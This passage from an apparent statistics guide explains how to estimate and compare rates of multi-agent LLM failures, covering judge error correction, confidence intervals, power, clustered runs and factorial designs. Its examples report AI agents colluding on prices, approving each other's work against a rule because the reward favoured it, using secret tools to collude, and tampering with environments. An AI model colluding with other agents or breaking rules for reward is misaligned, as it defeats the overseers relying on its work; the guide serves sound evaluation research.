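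The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of human-labelled runs. Suppose the judge cleared 95 of 100 clean runs, giving the 95% specificity. The exact 95% confidence interval for the specificity is then about 89% to 98%. At a specificity of 92%, the judge would flag 8% of runs even if the event never happened.

Lee and colleagues give an interval for the corrected rate that accounts for this uncertainty. If the judge flags 80 of 1,000 runs, and its errors were measured on 100 clean runs and 50 runs with the event, the interval is 0% to 8.2%. With 1,000 labelled clean runs instead of 100, it narrows to 1.1% to 6.3%. Running the agents more often would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates. When events are rare, it therefore makes sense to label mostly clean runs.

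### Why one set of error rates may not be enough

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how informative the judge is. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds of run equally often. As it approaches zero, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler found that the denominator can depend on which model's work the judge assesses. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting two models' scores with the judge's error rates on only one of them can reverse which appears better, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons.

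Long transcripts seem especially difficult to judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Longer transcripts may differ in other ways, so length may not be the only cause. Still, a judge's error rates on short conversations may not apply to long ones.

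If a judge makes errors at the same rates in the experimental condition and the baseline, the measured difference between them is smaller than the true difference but has the same direction. With the judge from the worked example, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.5. If the interaction changes how often the judge is wrong, the measured difference may also have the wrong direction.

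Something like this seems to have happened in a study that Rodrigues (2026) re-examined in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. Three agents planned a trip together, and one had the wrong destination in its instructions. When every agent could read the others' output, the share of facts that a judge marked as contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues had interpreted this as an error spreading through the team. But the judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake, and agents that can read one another's work have far more mistakes to report.

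Rodrigues fixed a new analysis plan and had three judges from different companies relabel the saved outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. The effect of sharing output on false assertions was −0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to just above zero. Of 50 outputs from the misinformed agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the claim. The new labels also come from language models, and people have not yet checked them, so some errors may still have spread. But a more accurate judge would not have fixed the original problem, because the old instructions defined the wrong event.

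### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, researchers need people to label a sample of runs from every condition without knowing the condition or the judge's verdict. At least two people should label each run, because their disagreement shows how clear the event definition is. In *Colosseum*, three annotators rated 36 transcripts. On whether collusion had occurred, their reliability was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the judge's ranking of the transcripts correlated with theirs at 0.67. On whether agents had tried to tamper with decisions in other channels, the figures fell to 0.64 and 0.37. *Colosseum* found no clear difference between the judge and an individual annotator, but 36 transcripts were enough to detect only a large one.

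Overall agreement is a poor measure when events are rare. If two runs in 100 show the event and the judge calls every run clean, it agrees with people 98% of the time but misses both events. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports kappas between 0.51 and 0.73 for a judge of multi-agent runs, measured against the majority view of four experts on 100 runs. The sample deliberately included runs that the judge had labelled each way. This is sensible when events are rare, but any calculation of sensitivity or specificity from such a sample has to correct for each run's chance of being chosen.

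Judges also do better on narrow questions than on broad ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares three judges with human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges' labels closely matched the human ones on specific questions, such as whether an agent had tampered with its environment. They did poorly on whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through long logs. Collusion and conformity are often hard to judge for the same reason, because the evidence can lie in how one message relates to a much earlier one.

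A random audit removes the need to assume that a judge's error rates are the same from one set of runs to another. Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 runs, or 8%, and people label a random 200 of them all. They find ten false flags and one missed event. The judge therefore overcounted by nine in 200, or 4.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 3.5%. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, a more elaborate version of this method kept the error in agents' estimated success rates below 0.3 percentage points on average, while correcting every agent's rate with the same sensitivity and specificity left errors of up to 24.5 points.

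The audit has to include runs that the judge did not flag. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a company's food-ordering agent whose automated check flagged none of 100 conversations. People who read the same conversations found 23 defects. The language-model judge often detected such problems, but its scoring form had no category for them, so it recorded nearly all the faults in orders and confirmations under "brand voice". The final check also did not use the judge's scores. With a sensitivity of zero and no false positives, the correction formula gives zero divided by zero, so it cannot estimate the true rate.

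## Estimating a rate from repeated runs

Suppose a researcher runs a system five times under one condition and sees the event three times. The observed rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. At the same observed rate, the interval narrows to 45% to 74% with 50 runs and 56% to 64% with 500. Its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs make it only about three times narrower.

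Five runs is common in this field. Nakamura and colleagues used five random seeds for most of their collusion experiments, which cost about $2,000 in total.

### The binomial model

These intervals assume that each of $n$ runs shows the event with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the other runs. The probability of seeing exactly $x$ events is then

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

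If the true rate is 60%, for example, five runs will produce exactly three events 35% of the time and one event or none 9% of the time.

The model also assumes that the researcher chose $n$ in advance and that the judge makes no mistakes. Pooling runs from different conditions breaks the assumption of a single $p$, so the calculations below treat one condition at a time.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

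The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval leaves out every rate that would make the observed count too unlikely. For three events in five runs, the lower limit is 14.7%, because at that rate three or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 94.7%, because at that rate three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that rate is. Its coverage is usually higher than 95%, so it is wider than it needs to be. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not insist on the guarantee.

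The Wilson interval aims for 95% coverage on average, without guaranteeing it at every rate. With $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, strongly when there are few runs and hardly at all when there are many.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the researcher believes about the rate before the experiment. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution after $x$ events in $n$ runs is $\text{Beta}(x+1,\, n-x+1)$, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. Given that prior, the rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval. A confidence interval does not support that statement, though people often read it that way. However, anyone who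 rejects the prior can also reject the Bayesian interval.

Many textbooks instead teach the normal approximation, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$.

| Events | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian (flat prior) | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 5 | 0–52% | 0–43% | 0.4–46% | 0–0% |
| 3 in 5 | 15–95% | 23–88% | 22–88% | 17–103% |
| 30 in 50 | 45–74% | 46–72% | 46–72% | 46–74% |
| 300 in 500 | 56–64% | 56–64% | 56–64% | 56–64% |

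The methods agree when there are hundreds of runs and the rate is moderate. With five runs, the normal approximation produces a rate above 100%, and with no events it gives a rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

The CLT-based interval also has less visible errors that are as troublesome. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and found that the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations. Adding data can also reduce coverage. Brown and colleagues calculate that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because a single event in 592 trials, which occurs about 15% of the time at that rate, gives an upper limit just below 0.5%. The interval then misses the true rate, as it does when a single event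 occurs in any larger number of trials.

For up to 40 trials, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a prior that gives slightly more weight to extreme rates. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also favours the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data, based on simulations with samples of fewer than 100. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 observations, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for smaller samples.

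The Wilson interval is less reliable at very low rates, which matters for safety. When the expected number of events is about 0.18, for example at a rate of 0.35% in 50 runs, its coverage falls to about 84% because a single event puts the lower limit above the true rate. The exact interval is safer when events are very rare or very common, or when someone will rely on the limit as a guarantee. A Bayesian interval is most useful when the researcher has relevant earlier evidence to include or wants the probability that one condition has a higher rate than another.

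### When no run shows the event

An event with a true rate of 5% per run has a 77% chance ($0.95^5$) of not appearing in five runs and a 60% chance of not appearing in ten. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit after a clean series. If the rate were $p$, then $n$ runs without an event would have probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

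$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. For higher confidence the 3 has to grow, and a 99% limit is about $4.6/n$.

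*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule of three for samples above 30. With five clean runs, the rule's $3/n$ gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%. Both use the whole 5% error allowance at the upper end, since a rate cannot be below zero. The table's exact limit is 52% because a two-sided interval splits the allowance into 2.5% at each end. A researcher who wants a two-sided exact interval to exclude a failure rate of 1% therefore needs 368 clean runs.

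A series of clean runs rules out high rates much better than it distinguishes between low ones. By Kaur's method, 299 clean runs are only about 4.5 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It would take 458 clean runs for that ratio to reach ten. The limits also depend on how reliably the judge detects events. With a judge that detects only 90% of them, it would take about 332 clean verdicts to exclude a 1% rate.

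### Comparing two conditions

Judging whether a behaviour is systematic requires comparing its rate with a baseline, and small experiments are even worse at comparing rates than at estimating a single one. Suppose the event occurs in three of five runs when agents can talk and in none of five when they cannot. Given three events in ten runs, chance alone would put all three in the same condition 17% of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, and it is well above the usual cut-off of 5%. If the event occurred in four of the five runs with communication and none without, the p-value would be 4.8%, just below the cut-off.

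With three runs per condition, no difference in event counts between two conditions can be significant at the 5% level. The largest possible difference is three events in one condition and none in the other. Of the 20 ways to assign three of the six runs to the first condition, two produce a difference that large, so the two-sided p-value is 10%.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) had enough runs for a clearer result. In each run, two agents repeatedly reviewed each other's work. A rule forbade them to approve work without seeing a complete log, but the log was too long to send and the reward favoured approval. Once a pair was colluding, Cahyono saved its history, replaced one agent with a fresh one, and continued. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, these pairs were colluding within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh (Fisher's test, p = 0.0025).

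The p-value does not tell a reader how large the effect is, which needs an interval for the difference between the rates. The statistician Robert Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, with Wilson limits $l_1, u_1$ and $l_2, u_2$, the lower limit of the difference is

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2},$$

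and the upper limit has the same form, with a plus sign, $u_1$ in place of $l_1$ and $l_2$ in place of $u_2$. For Cahyono's runs the difference is 60 percentage points, with an interval from 25 to 78. Keeping one colluder clearly made renewed collusion more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of three.

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating an interval for the difference. With 20 events in 50 runs against 10 in 50, the Wilson intervals are 28% to 54% and 11% to 33%, which overlap, but the interval for the difference is 2 to 36 percentage points, which excludes zero. A ratio of rates becomes infinite when the baseline has no events, however strong or weak the evidence is.

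Both calculations treat the two sets of runs as unrelated, but Cahyono started both from the same 15 saved histories. A paired test compares the two runs from each history, so differences between histories cancel out. In 12 of the 15 histories, collusion returned sooner when one colluder was kept, which gives a p-value of 0.34%. The saved histories all came from pairs that had already colluded, so the 13 in 15 is a rate of relapse and does not measure how often fresh pairs start colluding.

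### How many runs to plan

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. If an event never occurs at baseline and occurs in 60% of runs when agents interact, five runs per condition have only 34% power, because Fisher's test gives a significant result only if the event occurs in at least four of the five interacting runs. Ten runs per condition raise the power to 83%.

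Smaller differences need far more. For 80% power and a 5% cut-off, the approximate number of runs in each condition is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

This formula gives about 60 runs per condition to distinguish 30% from 10%, about 200 for 20% against 10%, and about 430 for 10% against 5%. Fisher's test is conservative and needs somewhat more runs, roughly 70 in the first case. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed unless the rates also fall.

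In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) show how comparisons can mislead without such planning. They ran each of six pairings of a coding agent with a language model 52 times on one machine-learning task and scored the results. When they compared pairings using only three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences they saw between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs per pairing. The study tested single agents and used graded scores, which carry more information per run than yes-or-no outcomes.

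Statistical power is a tool for planning experiments. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that power calculated after an experiment from the observed effect adds no information beyond the p-value. When the result is inconclusive, the interval for the difference is more useful because it shows which effects the data rule out.

### Testing many things and stopping early

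A researcher who tests ten behaviours with a 5% cut-off should expect half a false positive if interaction has no effect on any of them. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value of 0.5% or lower.

This correction can make it impossible for a small study to find a significant result. With five runs per condition, the most extreme result possible is five events against none, which has a p-value of 0.8%. None of ten such comparisons could pass, so the researcher would have to name one main comparison in advance or run more trials. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when the tests use the same runs, because their errors tend to coincide. Based on simulations, Arawjo favours methods that account for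 this, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, which estimates from the data how closely the tests are related. Arawjo recommends this procedure only with about 30 or more observations.

Checking the results repeatedly is another kind of multiple testing. If a researcher runs five equal batches, tests the difference after each and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, they will report a difference about 14% of the time when there is none. Confidence intervals have the same problem. The usual 95% coverage applies to a number of runs fixed in advance, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and can fail when the results determine when to stop.

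One solution is to plan the checks in advance. A researcher who will check after 50, 100, 150 and 200 runs can use a 98.75% interval each time, which keeps the chance that any of the four misses the true rate to at most 5%. A researcher who wants to check after every run can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals constructed so that all of them contain the true rate in 95% of experiments. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one would be at that point, but the researcher can stop whenever the estimate is precise enough.

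*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues for Bayesian stopping rules because the updated distribution depends on the prior and the data, not on why the runs stopped. That is correct, but it does not guarantee that 95% credible intervals would contain the true rate 95% of the time over many repetitions of the whole procedure with the same true rate. The argument also assumes that the model behaves the same way from the first run to the last.

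### What counts as an independent trial

Agents in one run influence one another, so the run is normally the unit, as it is with messages. Ten runs of twenty agents each then give $n = 10$ in the formulas above, even though they produce 200 agent-level results. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million data packets in one run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times.

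The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the observations from one run are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between runs}}{\text{variance between runs} + \text{variance within runs}}.$$

An ICC of 0 means that agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs. An ICC of 1 means that everyone in a run does the same thing. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent observations:

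$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC},$$

where $m$ is the number of observations per run. For 20 agents per run and an ICC of 0.3, it is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$. The 200 observations are worth about as much as $200/6.7 \approx 30$ independent ones, and an interval computed from $n = 200$ would be about 2.6 times too narrow.

Adding agents to each run barely increases the effective sample size. A run can never provide more information than $1/\text{ICC}$ independent observations, which is 3.3 here, so ten runs are equivalent to at most 33. Spreading the same 200 agents over 20 runs of ten would raise the effective sample size from 30 to 54, although groups of ten are a different condition and may behave differently. Clustering also matters when no failures are observed. If 300 agents in 15 runs all behave well, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure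 rate only if the agents acted independently. If the members of a group always act alike, there are only 15 independent trials, and the limit is about 18%.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, studied this correlation in groups of eight copies of one Qwen model. The copies differed only in a private briefing about how to divide a budget. They either discussed the budget for 30 rounds or did not interact. All of them answered a personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. In one scenario, the answers moved by 1.68 points with discussion and 0.76 without.

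Zheng and colleagues reduced each run to one average and compared eight runs with five. The 13 runs can be split into groups of those sizes in 1,287 ways, and no other split gave as large a difference, so the p-value is about 0.08%. But copies that wrote to themselves for a similar number of turns also moved by 1.45 points, so much of the change came from generating more text rather than from interacting with other copies.

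A shift in the average also differs from similarity within a run. Their direct estimates of the ICC ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, with a design effect of at most 1.9. A negative estimate means that agents within a run differed from each other slightly more than agents from different runs did. These estimates are imprecise because each condition had eight or fewer runs, but they suggest that questionnaire answers need a much smaller correction than the ICC of 0.3 above. An outcome such as consensus or a joint agreement could easily have an ICC close to 1, because it belongs to the group by definition.

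Even careful researchers sometimes count agents instead of runs. Zheng and colleagues reported that copies predicted the choices of their own discussion partners better than those of strangers, with p-values far below one in a million, based on 64 agents from eight runs. A comparable test with one number per run could not have produced a p-value below 1 in 256. The main comparison in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents (2026)* pooled games from three sequences of 50, in which agents gained access to a secret tool partway through. The paper labels the pooled tests exploratory because the games in a sequence share a history.

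If the event is defined for the whole run, the binomial methods correctly treat each run as one observation. For an average over agents or messages, the researcher can reduce each run to one number and analyse those numbers. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) does this with 30 runs of a simulated online forum, computing its intervals from the run-level results instead of from individual posts.

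Another method is to bootstrap by run. The researcher draws runs at random from the experiment, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, keeping all the agents and messages of each run together. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and calculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. Resampling individual messages would break up the conversations and hide the correlation that the method is supposed to capture.

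The bootstrap can only resample the runs that were observed. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, and if the event occurred in none of the runs, it will not appear in any resample, so the interval will be 0% to 0%. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals are almost always overconfident with fewer than 100 observations and advises against using them in that range.

### When runs depend on each other

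Separate runs are not automatically independent. If agents keep a memory file that the experimenter forgets to clear, a deal from one run can carry over to the next. If the software caches complete replies and returns the stored one whenever it sees the same prompt, 50 runs may be 50 copies of a single run. (Prompt caching, which many model providers use to cut costs, stores only the processing of the input and leaves the reply free to vary.)

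Temperature zero can have nearly the same effect on short tasks. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, repeats each of 225 short scenarios at temperature zero, and the answers hardly change between repeats. Treating every answer as independent would have raised the sample size to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Runs that start from the same point are also not independent. Cahyono reports that collusion resumed in 15 of 30 runs with another model, GPT-6-Luna, but these runs came from 15 histories, each used twice with a different agent replaced. If the two runs from a history always ended alike, the 30 runs would provide only as much information as 15 independent runs. Cahyono therefore compares the conditions history by history.

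Model updates are harder to control because they happen on the provider's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names and versions they could, but note that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. If a researcher runs the baseline one week and the interaction condition the next, an update in between will look like an effect of interaction. More runs will not remove this error and will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Mixing runs of the two conditions in random order spreads any update across both, and recording the date and model version of each run lets others check for a shift. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek, the interacting groups used the provider's model name "deepseek-chat" and the groups without interaction used "deepseek-v4-flash", with no record of the exact versions, so the comparison may partly be between two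 models.

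## Varying the conditions: from one rate to many

Even a precise estimate of a failure rate describes only one condition, and the rate may be very different under another. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the main experiment of Fish and colleagues with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, using 21 runs for each of the two prompts. Prices ended above the competitive level in 16 of 21 runs with the prompt that stressed profit and in 6 of 21 with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. Changing a few phrases in the prompt thus moved the rate by 48 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 67.

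Neither figure is a general rate of collusion among pricing agents. A more general claim would require testing more conditions and justifying the choice of those conditions.

### Choosing the conditions

The rate of a collective behaviour can depend on at least five things that an experimenter controls.

| What varies | Examples for pricing agents |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4, GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek |
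| Wording | A prompt that stresses profit or one that mentions undercutting |
| Incentives | Long-run or immediate profit, with or without fines for high prices |
| Communication | Whether agents can exchange messages or see each other's prices |
| Composition | How many sellers there are, and whether they all use the same model |

An experiment can miss a factor's effect by varying the factor too little. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the undercutting prompt telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, and the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo and colleagues told agents to give future profit no weight, and prices fell to the competitive level. The experiments used different models, but both varied patience, and someone who had read only about the milder change might conclude that patience is irrelevant.

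Some settings turn out to be unimportant. Garra compared three currency scales, found no detectable difference under either prompt, and used a single scale from then on. With seven runs per scale, only a large difference would have shown up.

Besides listing the factors, the researcher has to name the population of conditions that the result is about, such as the pricing agents that small online shops currently use. An ideal study would collect real prompts and settings from those shops and draw a random sample. Researchers can rarely do this. They usually pick conditions to test an idea, so their results strictly describe only those conditions, and more runs under the same conditions don't change that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks for single agents, where repeated attempts cannot correct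 an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The population can also change because sellers choose their own agents. When Fish and colleagues gave one agent the profit prompt and its rival the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent earned more. A shop that tested both prompts against a high-priced rival might well switch to the undercutting prompt, and the previous year's survey of prompts would then be out of date.

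Searching for the worst case requires a different procedure from estimating prevalence. The researcher keeps revising the prompt to make the failure worse, as in the blackmail study. The search can end with a condition that produces the failure in 90% of fresh runs. That rate is valid for that condition, but it doesn't show how common such conditions are.

To estimate prevalence, the researcher fixes the list of conditions, or the rule for drawing them, before seeing any results. This procedure is bad at finding uncommon dangers. If 1% of conditions are dangerous, a random sample of 40 will miss all of them 67% of the time. The two procedures work well in sequence. Once a search has found a bad prompt, the researcher can write 50 paraphrases of it by a fixed rule and measure how many also produce the failure. If only the original does, an operator is unlikely to use it by accident, although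 an attacker could still use it deliberately.

### Crossing the conditions

The simplest way to study several factors is to change one at a time and leave the others at their starting values. A factorial design instead runs every combination of the factors' values. Fish and colleagues used a 2 × 3 factorial design in their main experiment, with two prompts and three currency scales.

Factorial designs use runs efficiently. Suppose a researcher has 80 runs and two factors with two settings each. Changing one factor at a time requires three conditions of about 27 runs, so each comparison is between about 27 runs and 27 others. A 2 × 2 design has four conditions of 20 runs, but every run counts towards both comparisons, so the average effect of each factor comes from comparing 40 runs with the other 40.

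More importantly, a factorial design can reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss ideas for research projects, with 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for every set-up. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different ideas a collection contains. Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08. Teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65, and groups led by a senior expert scored about as low.

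The effect of seniority depends on the group's structure. The results above seem to show that seniority suppresses new ideas, but when Chen and colleagues tested groups without a hierarchy, senior personas produced more diverse ideas than junior ones. Replacing senior roles with junior ones would therefore help in one structure and do harm in the other, so a single number for "the effect of seniority" would not be useful to someone designing such a system.

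Small experiments often show apparent interactions between conditions but are too small to confirm them. Garra tested whether a warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market would lower prices. The table shows the average price across seven runs in each cell. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and the competitive price is 1.47.

| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
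| No warning | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 |

The warning went with a lower price under one prompt and a slightly higher price under the other. The gap between the prompts shrank from 0.33 to 0.13, and Garra notes that it was no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the warning reduced the gap. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.15 for the 0.20 reduction, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, and the warning may have had no effect on the gap. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size, so seven runs per cell were unlikely to be enough.

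Full factorial designs quickly become too large to run in a reasonable time. Five factors with four settings each make 1,024 conditions. The 100 main runs by Keppo and colleagues took 2,235 hours of computing, or about 22 hours each. At that pace, ten runs of each condition would take 26 years on the same equipment.

One solution is a fractional factorial design, which runs a balanced subset of the combinations. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations. A researcher can run 16 of them, letting the settings of four factors determine the setting of the fifth, and still estimate all five average effects and all ten pairwise interactions. This requires assuming that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Another solution is to draw conditions at random from the full grid. This gives less precise information about individual factors but an unbiased estimate of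 the average rate across the grid.

### Dividing the runs among conditions

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between testing many conditions a few times each and testing a few conditions many times each. The right choice depends on how much the rates differ between conditions.

Suppose the conditions are a random sample from a population in which the true rate $p_c$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. With $N$ runs, the observed rate in condition $c$ is

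$$\hat p_c = \mu + (p_c - \mu) + (\hat p_c - p_c).$$

The first bracket is how far this condition lies from the population mean, and its variance is $\tau^2$. The second bracket is the luck of the $N$ runs. By the binomial model its variance is $p_c(1-p_c)/N$, which averages $v/N$ over the population, where $v$ is the mean of $p_c(1-p_c)$. Luck is zero on average in every condition, so the brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Averaging over $M$ independent conditions divides the total by $M$:

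$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\tau^2 + v/N}{M}.$$

More runs per condition shrink only $v/N$. More conditions shrink everything.

For example, if the mean rate $\mu$ and the standard deviation between conditions $\tau$ are both 0.3, the within-condition variance is $v = \mu - \mu^2 - \tau^2 = 0.3 - 0.09 - 0.09 = 0.12$. The table shows the standard error of the average rate in percentage points.

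| Conditions | Runs per condition | Total runs | Standard error for the population | Standard error for the tested conditions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

With ten conditions, 450 extra runs reduce the standard error for the population by only about one point. Even infinitely many runs on those ten conditions would leave it at 9.5 points. Using 150 extra runs to test 30 more conditions cuts the original standard error in half.

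The last column applies when only these ten conditions matter, for example because a company operates exactly ten markets. The differences between them are then not a source of error, so $\tau^2$ drops out and extra runs are well worth doing. A study that reports the 1.5 as its margin of error but draws conclusions about pricing agents in general understates its uncertainty by a factor of more than six.

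Milletarì and Kundu derive the same formula for single agents that attempt each task several times, and make the same distinction between a fixed benchmark and the wider population of tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two sources of variance, also without interaction between agents. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems with two prompts, repeating each combination of model, problem and prompt five times. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five, so repeating the problem added little. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for a typical model's score by 14%, and for the most erratic model's by 23%.

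Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling all the runs as if they were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures. It would also help more where rates are moderate; in the example with a mean rate of 0.3, it could narrow the interval by up to 35%.

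The table might suggest testing as many conditions as possible and running each once. That gives the most precise average for a given number of runs, but it cannot show which conditions have high rates or separate $\tau^2$ from luck. Conditions also cost money, since someone has to write the prompts, set up the market and check that the judge works there. If a new condition costs $k$ times as much as a run, the formula that Zhou and colleagues use gives the best number of runs per condition as

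$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{v}{\tau^2}\,k}.$$

In the example, five runs per condition would be best if setting up a condition took about 19 times the resources of running it once. Precision changes slowly near the optimum, so a rough estimate of this ratio is good enough. A pilot with two or three runs of each condition is enough for a first estimate of $v$ and $\tau^2$.

### What to expect in a new condition

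Operators usually need the rate for their own conditions, such as a new market where they are about to deploy agents, rather than the average rate. A hierarchical model can help estimate the rate in a particular condition. It treats each condition's rate as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates the distribution and the individual rates together.

One effect is that the model pulls extreme observations towards the overall mean. A simple version estimates the rate in condition $c$ as

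$$w\,\hat p_c + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v/N}.$$

With the values from the example and five runs, $w$ is 0.79. A condition with five events in five runs gets an estimate of 85% instead of 100%, and one with no events gets 6% instead of zero. With 50 runs, $w$ rises to 0.97, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the condition's own data. This correction is particularly useful for the condition with the highest observed rate, which usually ranks first partly by luck.

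The model can also give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the rate in a new condition 95% of the time. This interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the average rate. In the example with 40 conditions of five runs, the confidence interval would be about 20% to 40%. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the prediction interval would run from almost 0% to 95%. About 15% of conditions would have a rate below 1%, and about a quarter would have a rate above 50%. An estimate that agents collude in 30% of runs on average, give or take 10 points, would therefore be useless for predicting the rate in almost any particular market, even if it were correct for the population.

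Adding more conditions would narrow the confidence interval but not the prediction interval, because the rates really do differ that much between conditions. The only way to predict better is to find which features go with high rates and include them in the model. If most of the variation depends on whether agents see each other's prices, separate prediction intervals for the two cases could both be fairly narrow.

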